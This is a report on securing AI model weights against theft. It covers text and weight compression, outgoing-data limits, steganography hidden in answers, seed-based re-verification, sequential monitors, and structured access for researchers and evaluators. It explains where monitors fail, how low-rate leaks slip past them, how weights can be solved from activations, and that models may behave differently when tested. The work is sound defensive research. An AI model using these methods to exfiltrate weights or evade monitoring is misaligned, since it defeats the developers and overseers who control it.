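| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
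| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |

The method isn't yet a substitute for sending the answer. Most of the improvement came from giving Haiku a second attempt, and on the competition problems Opus's answers didn't help at all. The test also favored the method, because the researchers showed Opus the correct solution before it answered, which no real service could do. They didn't test essays, advice or other open-ended writing.

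### Compressing the weights

A thief can also compress the weights, and has more freedom than a company that needs its compressed model to run quickly and work well right away. The thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later by training it on other computers.

Brown and colleagues designed a compression method that reduces how much data a thief has to send. It splits each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a shared list of typical groups. The thief then has to send only the list and, for each group, the number of the entry that replaced it. With groups of eight weights and a list of 256 entries, each number takes 8 bits, or 1 bit per weight. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, for up to four rounds in all.

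They tried it on Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each. After compression to 1.15 bits per weight and repair training, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The repair training used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in the original training. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would score, so the compressed weights had kept most of the model's knowledge.

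The evidence is weaker than this result suggests. The compressed model became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, even though its test score held up. The score of a larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight and still dropped five points at 3 bits. Qwen2-7B's repair training was 20 times shorter, which may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that longer training would remove it.

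Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B might compress to 0.1 bits per weight, 160 times smaller than the original. They inferred this from how closely the restored weights matched the real ones, but a close match doesn't guarantee good answers, and they never ran the restored model on a test. Even the 32-fold compression in their theft model is optimistic for the thief, because it means half a bit per weight, and the small Qwen model had already dropped to 48.4% at 0.58 bits.

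Defenders have had little success so far in making weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model to make its weights less alike, but this made them only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

Greenblatt also recommends regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. But Brown and colleagues found that a thief could use singular value decomposition to realign the pieces of a layer. They restored one layer easily, but restoring a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

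Hiding a mark in the weights that records the time and the server worked better. The mark takes a tenth of a second to compute and survived moderate further training, but it wasn't tested against a thief who tries to remove it. It could show the company which server leaked the weights, though it can't stop a theft.

### A terabyte model behind a terabyte limit

Rinberg's companion post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, calculates how much text compression would help in the worst case, where an intruder takes over the entire outgoing connection. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1 terabyte. If customers receive 1 terabyte of text a day, the limit on outgoing data must be at least that high, so the intruder could send out the whole model in one day.

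If the provider compresses text to a tenth of its size, it can lower the limit to 100 gigabytes a day, and stealing the weights takes ten days. The post counts two bytes per token, close to the 15 bits used to calculate the measured compression ratios, so it is fair to apply those ratios here. But the intruder can also compress the weights, and at 1.15 bits per weight, the model shrinks to 144 gigabytes.

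| Daily limit | Weights at 8 bits (1 TB) | Weights at 1.15 bits (144 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, plain text | 1 day | 3.5 hours |
| 100 GB, compressed text | 10 days | 1.4 days |

If both sides use compression, the provider is only slightly better off than if neither does. The estimate of 1.4 days depends on a trillion-weight model surviving compression as well as one with 1.5 billion weights did. If the thief needed 3 bits per weight, the theft would take 3.8 days.

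Limiting outgoing data protects small files much less well. In the post's example, a team runs a public model in its own building with a private adapter of 100 megabytes. If the team's normal work needs 1 gigabyte of outgoing data a day, an intruder can take the adapter in 2.4 hours. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size extends that to one day. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes the same distinction for thieves who hide data in answers, where leak rates too low to extract a whole model are still high enough to extract a small secret. A developer therefore has to protect adapters, passwords and encryption keys in other ways.

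### Traffic, sites and spare capacity

The estimate of a terabyte of daily traffic is rough and probably too low. The post starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. It assumes that half of these were output and that OpenAI produces about four times as much as OpenRouter. But the post counts a trillion tokens as 500 gigabytes, when at two bytes each they take up 2 terabytes. With that corrected, its assumptions give 4 terabytes a day for OpenAI. At that rate, an intruder using the whole connection could take a 1-terabyte model in six hours. If the provider compressed its text to a tenth of its size and narrowed the connection to match, the theft would take two and a half days.

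Traffic has also been growing fast. A commenter on the post estimated from Google's published figures that its models produced about 7 terabytes a day in July 2025, or 700 gigabytes at each of ten data centres, and that the volume had since grown roughly sixteenfold. Models have grown too. The commenter's final estimate was 1 to 10 terabytes of daily output per data centre, for models of 1 to 10 terabytes. If both keep growing at the same pace, the time needed to steal the weights stays about the same, but for a company that serves a small model to a rapidly growing public, it gets shorter every month.

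Spreading the service over ten sites lets each site have a tenth of the total outgoing limit, so an intruder in one site needs ten times as long to copy out the weights. But every site holds a complete copy, so an intruder who gets into all ten can take a different tenth from each and finish as quickly as over a single connection with the full limit. Since the sites usually run the same software, a flaw that lets an intruder into one may let them into the others.

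Images, voice and video need much more bandwidth than text, as the theft times above show. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce pictures or sound. The language model sends those systems only short instructions, so its outgoing connection can stay narrow. This doesn't work for a secret model that generates the images or speech itself.

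Another commenter objected that people would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. That is right, so the one-day figure is too pessimistic for the defender. An intruder who takes only a tenth of the connection to avoid being noticed needs ten times as long.

But a provider also needs spare capacity for busy hours, and a thief can use it without interrupting anyone. Suppose compressed answers take up 100 gigabytes a day and the limit is 200. The thief can send out 100 gigabytes a day while every customer still gets an answer. The theft would take ten days, or 1.4 with compressed weights, the same as if the thief used the whole connection under the lower limit. Rinberg replied that a provider can allow short bursts and still cap the total for the day. If that cap were only 10% above normal traffic, the thief would need 100 days for the full weights and about 14 for the compressed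 ones.

Rinberg sees the limit as a way to gain time, because it stretches the theft to days or weeks and gives the security team a chance to find it. Without a limit, an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each and finish before anyone could react. The limit can be very simple, fewer than 200 lines of code by Rinberg's estimate, or just a slow cable, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly than they can check a serving program.

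The security team still has to find the theft in that time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends combining limits with checks on the answers, and letting a message leave the server only if it matches an incoming request.

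## Can stolen data hidden inside ordinary answers be detected?

A provider can restrict its outgoing connection but can't close it, because it has to send customers their answers. In the attack Brown and colleagues model, the thief hides the weights in those answers, a technique called steganography. This can work because a sentence usually has several good continuations, so a thief who controls the inference server can use the choice of words to encode a message that an accomplice with an ordinary account can read.

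To detect the theft, the provider has to check whether the words in the answers are the ones its model would have generated. Measuring the volume of outgoing data won't reveal it, since the answers are no longer than usual.

### Screening the text

In 2024, Karvonen, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed having a small language model read everything that leaves the data centre and block or flag any text that surprises it. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity. If the small model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $q_1,\dots,q_n$, then

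$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log q_k\right).$$

A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Weights written out directly as tokens would be gibberish, with an enormous perplexity. The filter would also still work despite many false alarms. Karvonen calculates that if a provider let through 100 megabytes of flagged text every day, stealing a 2-terabyte model would still take 20,000 days.

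Such a filter passes fluent text even when the text hides data. Cryptographers showed in 2002 that hiding so much data in natural-sounding language is possible in principle, though Karvonen later expected it to be extremely hard. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025; also titled with "Detect" in place of "Prevent") restates the 2002 result. If standard cryptography is sound, then for any efficient test of the text, there is a way to hide data that passes almost as often as honest text does.

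However, hidden data can't exceed the unpredictability of ordinary answers. A token chosen freely from a typical vocabulary could carry about 16 bits. In the compression tests with Mistral 7B, real chatbot answers shrank to about 2.7 bits per token, so fluent text of that kind can hide no more than that. Even a perfect text filter would therefore slow a thief only about sixfold.

A detector that checks only average surprise can also miss changes to a model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) ran a degraded version of a model and adjusted its temperature until its average surprise matched the original's. Such a detector then did little better than chance.

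### Re-running a secret sample

A provider can do much better because it knows the random numbers behind each answer. A server generates these numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, "dog" 0.3 and "bird" 0.2. One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so that "dog" covers 0.5 to 0.8. If the seed produces 0.62, the server has to send "dog". Any of the three words would look natural to a reader, but anyone who knows the seed can tell that only "dog" is correct.

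Rinberg and colleagues use the sampling seed to check answers after the fact. The API server logs every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random, keeps its selection secret, and repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model. It compares each token in the answer with the token the seed should have produced, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

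The verification server processes the prompt and the logged answer together in a single pass and computes, for each position, which token should have followed the logged text up to that point. If it generated a new answer instead, one different token near the start could change everything after it. Processing text in a single pass is also typically three to ten times faster than generating it.

The sample of answers checked can be small. If an intruder has altered 1% of all answers, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers, so the larger sample is about 0.0025% of that day's answers. An intruder who could predict which answers would be checked would alter only the others.

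### Why honest answers don't match exactly

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 plus 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

An inference server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the order in which it adds numbers can depend on the batch size, which changes with traffic. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines identified this in September 2025 as the main reason a model can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling switched off. Different chips and serving programs also add numbers in different orders.

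Mixture-of-experts models are even noisier. They send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts receive it. If an expert can take only a limited number of tokens at once, the choice may also depend on other customers' requests.

In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model with sampling switched off gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times. Still, most of the text in repeated answers is the same. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. The figure was 99.8% for a small Llama model that they ran on their own machines.

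In *DiFR*'s tests, more than 98% of tokens matched between server and verifier, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. Its method, Token-DiFR, measures how close each call was. Many servers add a random number, generated from the seed, to each token's logit and send the token with the highest total. The verifier recalculates these totals,

$$s_i=z_i+T g_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the logit, $g_i$ the random number and $T$ the temperature. It then subtracts the total of the token that the server sent from the highest total. Suppose the totals are 7.31 for "cat", 7.30 for "dog" and 4.00 for "bird". The server should have sent "cat". If it sent "dog", the gap is only 0.01, and a rounding difference could easily explain it. Rounding is a much less plausible explanation for "bird", where the gap is 3.31.

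Rinberg and colleagues use this gap to estimate the likelihood that an honest server, with ordinary rounding noise, would have sent the token. The provider measures the noise on honest traffic and flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold leaves less room for hidden data but flags more honest tokens.

### How much can still get through

A likelihood threshold limits the leak however cleverly the intruder hides the data. Suppose the verifier measures improbability in bits, so that a probability of $2^{-k}$ counts as $k$ bits, and accepts an answer of $L$ tokens only if its improbability averages at most $t$ bits per token. An honest server with the same seed would then produce each accepted answer with a probability of at least $2^{-Lt}$. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, there are at most $2^{Lt}$ such answers. Picking one of them conveys at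 most

$$\log_2 2^{Lt}=L\,t\ \text{ bits}.$$

At a threshold of 0.08 bits per token, for example, a 500-token answer can carry at most 40 bits, or five bytes, of hidden data. This limit holds even if the intruder and the accomplice both know the seed, but only if the provider estimates the likelihoods correctly.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models, with roughly 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They counted the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position and assumed an attacker could exploit all of them, rather than simulating a theft. Their likelihood estimates gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, so they added a second test. It classes an unlikely token as "suspicious" if the model ranked it near the top, and as "dangerous" otherwise.

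For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, less than 0.5% of the theoretical capacity for hidden data remained, making theft more than 200 times slower. At a terabyte of traffic a day, copying a 1-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The one-day theft uses the full 16 bits per token, so its answers would be gibberish that a simple text filter could catch. Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits, so compared with the 2.7 bits that fluent text might carry, the improvement is closer to 30 times. The thief could also compress the weights first. If a 1-terabyte model still worked after being compressed to 144 gigabytes, the theft would take 29 days instead of 200. An attacker who also controls the prompts may be able to halve the slowdown to about 100 times, according to *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against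 Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026).

The time needed to steal a model also depends on traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates the remaining capacity for hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token and considers a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Together, the chips could leak 40 million bits a second, or a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster is fully busy and the intruder controls every answer.

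Rinberg and colleagues give two false-positive rates for the 0.5% result, below $10^{-2}$ (1%) in their abstract and $10^{-2}$% (0.01%) in their introduction. At 1%, more than 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token, compared with about 5% at 0.01%. The smaller figure is probably right, since their graphs show the rate in percent and a later test of the same rule produced a rate close to 0.01%.

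### Adding up evidence across answers

Even if only 0.01% of honest tokens were flagged, a busy service would flag them constantly. Rinberg and colleagues leave the provider to decide how many flagged tokens justify an investigation. A patient thief could also leak so little in each answer that no single answer looks suspicious.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr designed a monitor for this problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. For each answer, it checks whether the server disagreed with the verifier at any position where the right token's lead over the runner-up exceeded a certain size. It does this for seven different sizes. The monitor takes the lead into account because between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained a mismatch somewhere. Honest servers disagreed with the verifier roughly 10% to 40% of the time where the top two tokens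 were almost tied, but less than 0.1% of the time where the leader was far ahead.

From honest answers, it first makes a cautious estimate $q$ of how often this happens for each size. It then places a series of bets that the rate has risen. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

$$1+\lambda(A-q),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it didn't. The monitor sets the size of the bet, $\lambda$, using only earlier answers. If $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 5, a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and an answer without one halves it. When mismatches occur at the honest rate of 10%, the average multiplier is $0.1\times5.5+0.9\times0.5=1$, so the monitor gains nothing by betting. When they occur more often, the evidence can grow quickly.

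The monitor averages the evidence for the seven sizes and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only games that are fair or worse, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. The same bound limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for an unlucky estimate of $q$, so the chance of even one false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 1%.

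They tested it on 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each model and type of attacker, drawing the answers at random from a fixed pool. One attacker did not know the seed, while the other knew it and leaked data at three different rates.

| Model | Without the seed: median answers before the alarm | With the seed: bits leaked per token | With the seed: sequences caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
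| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.007, 0.018, 0.036 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.010, 0.026, 0.047 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.010, 0.024, 0.046 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.007, 0.017, 0.030 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every sequence and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who has the seed knows the verifier's expected token and noise tolerance. The monitor caught this attacker at the higher leak rates on the first two models but almost never on the other two, which are mixture-of-experts models with noisier honest answers. Four models are too few to tell whether the mixture-of-experts design is the cause.

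Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also applied the earlier rule to the same answers, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in 98% to 100% of honest sequences and never caught the attacker without the seed. Rinberg's team had not proposed raising the alarm at a single token, so the result applies only to this use of their rule. It also helps to establish the false-positive rate. The 98.4% for Llama implies that only about four of the 250 honest answers in its pool contained a dangerous token. The pool had about 52,000 tokens, and a 1% rate would have flagged about 520 of them.

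These results may be better than a real service could achieve. The test server handled one request at a time, which removes the noise from changing batch sizes. The 1% guarantee also requires the provider to estimate the honest rates while the server is free of intruders, and to estimate them again when its customers' prompts or its software change. It is also unclear which answers to monitor together. A thief might use one customer's account, one machine or a few tokens from every customer's answers, and evidence that is strong in one grouping may be too diluted to notice in another.

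### Why a key is easier to steal than a model

A thief who stays below the monitor's limits needs a long time to copy a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a terabyte of text a day would carry about 1.9 gigabytes of stolen data. Copying a 1-terabyte model would take more than 500 days, or about 76 if the thief could compress it to 144 gigabytes.

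An encryption key is only 256 bits long. At the lowest rate tested on that model, a key would fit into about 38,000 tokens, or roughly 135 answers of the length used in the test. The monitor caught none of the sequences at that rate, even after 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that someone who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key. A developer can reduce this risk by encrypting backups with a different key from the one its inference servers use. Customers' private data is also small enough to leak this way.

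### What the check depends on

The mathematical bound covers only the words of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an intruder cannot use a side channel, such as varying the delay between messages to send a signal. They also assume that nobody can tamper with the logs, and that every message leaving the server answers a logged request. If an intruder can send one answer and log another, the verifier will approve the logged answer, which no customer received.

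The verification server must also be trustworthy, but it holds another readable copy of the weights and may run the same software that let the intruder into the first server. It is easier to protect because it doesn't serve customers and can run slowly. Its outgoing connection can also be limited to little more than a verdict on each answer. Rinberg and colleagues suggest putting the server under a separate team, running it in an enclave, or using code from before the break-in.

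Running different software on the verifier than on the server would make it harder for one flaw to compromise both, but it would also add noise. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the serving program caused discrepancies about as large as those from deliberately reducing numerical precision. The verifier worked best when its chips and software matched the server's.

Cryptographic proofs could let a verifier check the calculation without holding the weights, but they are far too slow for a busy service. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), processing a single run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took about 13.9 hours, although checking the resulting proof took only 46 seconds.

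Rinberg and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about who can choose the random seeds. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose their own, but an appendix requires that they can't, because someone who controls the random numbers could hide data in choices that look perfectly honest. The appendix's requirement is safer. An intruder who takes over an ordinary inference server probably gets the seed too, since that server makes the random choices.

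A provider could keep the seed secret by moving those choices to a separate machine, or by having a trusted machine release the random numbers one token at a time, though this would add communication between machines. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that about 2% of positions leave a real choice, usually between two tokens. If the intruder can't predict or search for those positions, the leak falls to roughly 0.02 bits per token. They caution that an attacker might find prompts with more such positions.

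Withholding logprobs from customers also helps. The attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested rely on an accomplice who receives logprobs with each answer. Anthropic's API has no field for them, and Google has marked its logprob options as deprecated for Gemini 3 models. A slower attack might still work from the text alone.

None of the tests covered speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. The server would have to record how it chose each token so that the verifier could repeat the process. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an intruder more freedom to choose tokens that encode stolen data.

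These checks are useful to a provider even if nobody tries to steal its weights. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into its models' English answers and went unnoticed for weeks. In their tests, Token-DiFR needed no more than 300 tokens to reliably recognise a model whose weights had been cut to 4 bits. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and its standard score missed a small change in temperature when the server and verifier used different chips.

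### Removing the noise

If an honest server always gave exactly the same answer for the same seed, the verifier could treat every mismatch as a fault or an attack, and a re-run would expose any data hidden in the choice of words. Thinking Machines showed in 2025 that this is possible by making the order of additions independent of the batch size. This increased running time by about 61.5%, and the developers of SGLang, a popular serving program, later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*.

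In January, *LLM-42* (2026) still judged the approach a poor fit for real services because one request that needed a reproducible answer could slow the whole batch, cutting the server's output by 56%. The slowdown has since shrunk. In June, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) described a leading open model that uses reproducible calculations throughout with minimal slowdown. In August, *CoRun* (2026) produced reproducible answers at rates 15% to 324% higher than the earlier method. By September, *Vosti* (2026) listed SGLang, vLLM and DeepSeek among the production systems with related modes.

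Exact matching would make the likelihood estimates unnecessary and let the provider catch slow leaks with far fewer checks. But the verifier would need the same chip model and calculation code as the server. A provider that serves one AI model on several generations of hardware would need a matching verifier for each.

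## Which work still needs the weights themselves?

Upload limits and checks on answers protect the weights from an intruder on the machines that serve customers. A developer's own researchers may have a much easier route to the weights because they train and study the same models every day, but few of them have a reason to hold a copy.

### Training a model without holding it

In October 2025, Redwood Research argued that an interface like Tinker could serve most, perhaps the vast majority, of the research inside the leading AI companies. Its "informed guess" was that 90% of the researchers there who fine-tune models do so by running scripts on machines with access to the weights. A script that loads the weights can do anything with them, including saving another copy. The copy would be larger than most files, but researchers often produce very large files, and a thief could split the copy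 up and take out one piece at a time.

Direct access also lets a researcher run or retrain the model without leaving a log. An insider could misuse the model. Companies also use models to monitor other work, and an insider with a private copy of the monitor could test tricks on it until one got past. The same risks apply to the AI agents that now do research for these companies, since an agent that runs training scripts has the same access as a person who does.

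With an interface like Tinker, the researcher writes the training algorithm and the server keeps the weights. Redwood thinks this would cover most work on reinforcement learning, new training tasks, and how training shapes a model's personality. The server could also train all of a model's weights instead of an adapter, but that would lose the savings from processing several researchers' jobs together.

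Redwood also lists work that the interface can't support. Researchers could do most of it on a less capable model whose theft would do little harm, such as an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training).

| Work | What the researcher has to change or see | Possible substitute for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Making models run faster | How the chips carry out the calculation | Early checkpoints |
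| Pretraining | The whole training process | Small models |
| New methods of updating weights | The update step itself | Small models or early checkpoints |
| Quantization (storing weights at lower precision) | The stored numbers | Possibly none |
| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | Internal values | None, if the question is about the best model |

Redwood would consider the change a big win even if 10% of researchers kept direct access. At a company where 500 people fine-tune models, Redwood's guess implies that 450 now work on machines with the weights, and the change would cut that to 50. That is still more than the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted for a whole company.

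Redwood was unsure whether such an interface would waste computing power. Each training step needs a couple of trips across the network, and researchers have less freedom to tune the code to their experiment. But a shared server can combine jobs that would otherwise run separately. If AI takes over more of the research, Redwood expects companies to put more labour into saving computing power, which would make them less tolerant of an inefficient interface.

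A malicious researcher could also misuse the interface by training a model to behave badly in ways that monitors miss. Redwood says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this.

There is little evidence that companies already work this way. Redwood named no leading developer that trains its own models through such an interface, and its 90% figure doesn't come from a survey. It did report that researchers were "thrilled" to use central servers for running models because they no longer had to host the models themselves. It also acknowledged that many company staff had known of a design this flexible before it did, so similar tools may exist in-house. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve an employee's access to the weights also suggests some tightening, but a company could apply that rule to people and still let training scripts load the weights. Tinker shows that the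 design is practical for outside customers, but not that a leading company's researchers would accept it for their daily work.

### Performance engineers

An engineer who wants to make a model faster often doesn't need its trained weights, because multiplying by a random matrix of the same shape takes about as long. The trained values matter more in a mixture-of-experts model, where they affect how evenly work is divided among the chips, but an early checkpoint should be realistic enough for most of those tests.

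Quantization is harder to do without access to the weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, and the best choice of values depends on the weights being rounded. The engineer could send the server a rounding method and get back the compressed model's test scores. But if the scores are bad, the engineer will want to know which layer caused the problem, and an interface that returns only scores can't show that.

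Performance engineers also write code that runs on the inference servers, so removing their direct access to the weights achieves little unless other people review that code.

### Experiments on a model's internals

Interpretability researchers look at the vectors that pass between a model's layers, called activations, and often change them to see what happens. To test whether some direction $v$ represents politeness, for example, a researcher might add it to the internal vector $h$ at one layer,

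$$h' = h+\alpha v,$$

and check whether the answers become more polite as $\alpha$ increases. An ordinary API offers no way to do this.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that runs such experiments remotely. NNsight extends PyTorch, a standard toolkit for programming neural networks, so that a researcher's program builds a description of an experiment instead of running it immediately. This description, called an "intervention graph", lists the internal values to read or change and the calculations to do with them. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service, runs the graph on a model it hosts and returns the results. Many researchers can then use one copy of a model that none of them could afford to run.

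Hosting costs are an obstacle for academics even when the weights are free. Stored at one byte each, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed the machine-learning literature and found a growing gap in research on the internals of the largest models.

NDIF works with open-weight models, so it has no secret weights to protect. A company that offered the same access to a secret model could accidentally reveal its weights. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a secret $2\times2$ matrix $W$, and the interface shows the layer's input and output. The input $(1,1)$ gives $(1,3)$, and the input $(1,2)$ gives $(0,6)$. The inputs differ by $(0,1)$, so the difference between the outputs, $(-1,3)$, is the second column of $W$. Subtracting that column from the first output gives the first column, $(2,0)$.

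For a larger layer, put the inputs side by side as the columns of $X$ and the outputs as the columns of $Y$. Then

$$Y=WX,\qquad W=YX^{-1},$$

provided that $X$ is square and its columns are independent. A layer with an input of 8,192 numbers needs 8,192 independent vectors, and a single long prompt contains that many tokens. Rounding would blur the result, but more tokens would help to correct it. Carlini and colleagues couldn't get past the last layer because they saw only the model's final scores. Somebody who can see the activations at every layer can solve for each matrix separately.

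The company can guard against this by limiting what an experiment returns. At two bytes per number, the outputs in this example take up 134 megabytes, and the inputs take up another 134. An experiment that returns one number per prompt reveals far less. That is enough to test a hypothesis the researcher already has, but interpretability researchers often look through raw activations to find a hypothesis.

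In principle, no experiment requires handing over the file, because a server can compute anything about $W$ that a researcher could compute from a copy. But an interface flexible enough to run any analysis could also run one that copies the weights. The company therefore has to approve each new kind of analysis, as Shevlane proposed for outside researchers' tools, and the researcher has to wait while someone reads the code. I expect this to work better for a finished method than for a week of trial and error.

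*Structured Access for Third Party Research* lists what outside researchers would want from such a service, including control over how the model picks tokens, fine-tuning with a custom loss, the ability to inspect and modify activations, and access to "model families" that vary in size and amount of fine-tuning. A server can supply all of these. Researchers would also want details of the architecture, training process and training data, which the company would have to disclose.

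### What an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case that auditors need to do more than send queries. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most promising for defeating a model's safeguards, instead of guessing from its answers alone. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the model's refusals normally hide. A company could provide both through a richer interface while keeping the weights locked.

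*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also considers their results guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee looks doubtful for current models, which may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, showed this, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

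*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a workable arrangement has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. A developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them, so an evaluator who works entirely on the developer's machines gives up some protection in exchange for access.

Evaluators increasingly want to see how a company made its model. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. To assess a training run fully, Apollo Research would look at intermediate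 checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received, and the developer's response to warning signs. Of these, only the checkpoints contain weights, and an evaluator can test them through an interface.

### Guests with company laptops

Companies have started to let evaluators work in their offices. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which "never left the premises".

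This kind of secure room lets evaluators read material that a company would never send them, and makes it hard to take files away. It can't stop them from remembering what they read. A company could also use such a room for direct work on weights, using a machine with no outside connection, but this review covered monitoring software.

That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced longer arrangements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details of Anthropic's, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms OpenAI published on November 16.

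| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company hardware, office space, and internal systems much like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Answers from checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | One large reinforcement learning run |
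| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | Six weeks; no publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, through its own analysis platform | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

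Neither company has said that these evaluators may copy weight files. METR is very unlikely to have that permission from Anthropic, which bars it from seeing the architecture, because a readable weight file shows the dimensions of every matrix. OpenAI promised assessors "model checkpoints" in its announcement, and checkpoints are weights. But an interface could provide the access described in OpenAI's terms for METR, which refer to "sampling" checkpoints, and by UA.News, which reports that Apollo can send queries to them.

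Goodfire probably works closest to the weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* that Goodfire's researchers monitor training with their company's interpretability platform and have access to internal signals from the training process. If those signals include raw activations in bulk, they could reveal the layers that produced them. OpenAI would then need to control what leaves the platform as carefully as it controls the weight file.

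### What the evaluators complain about

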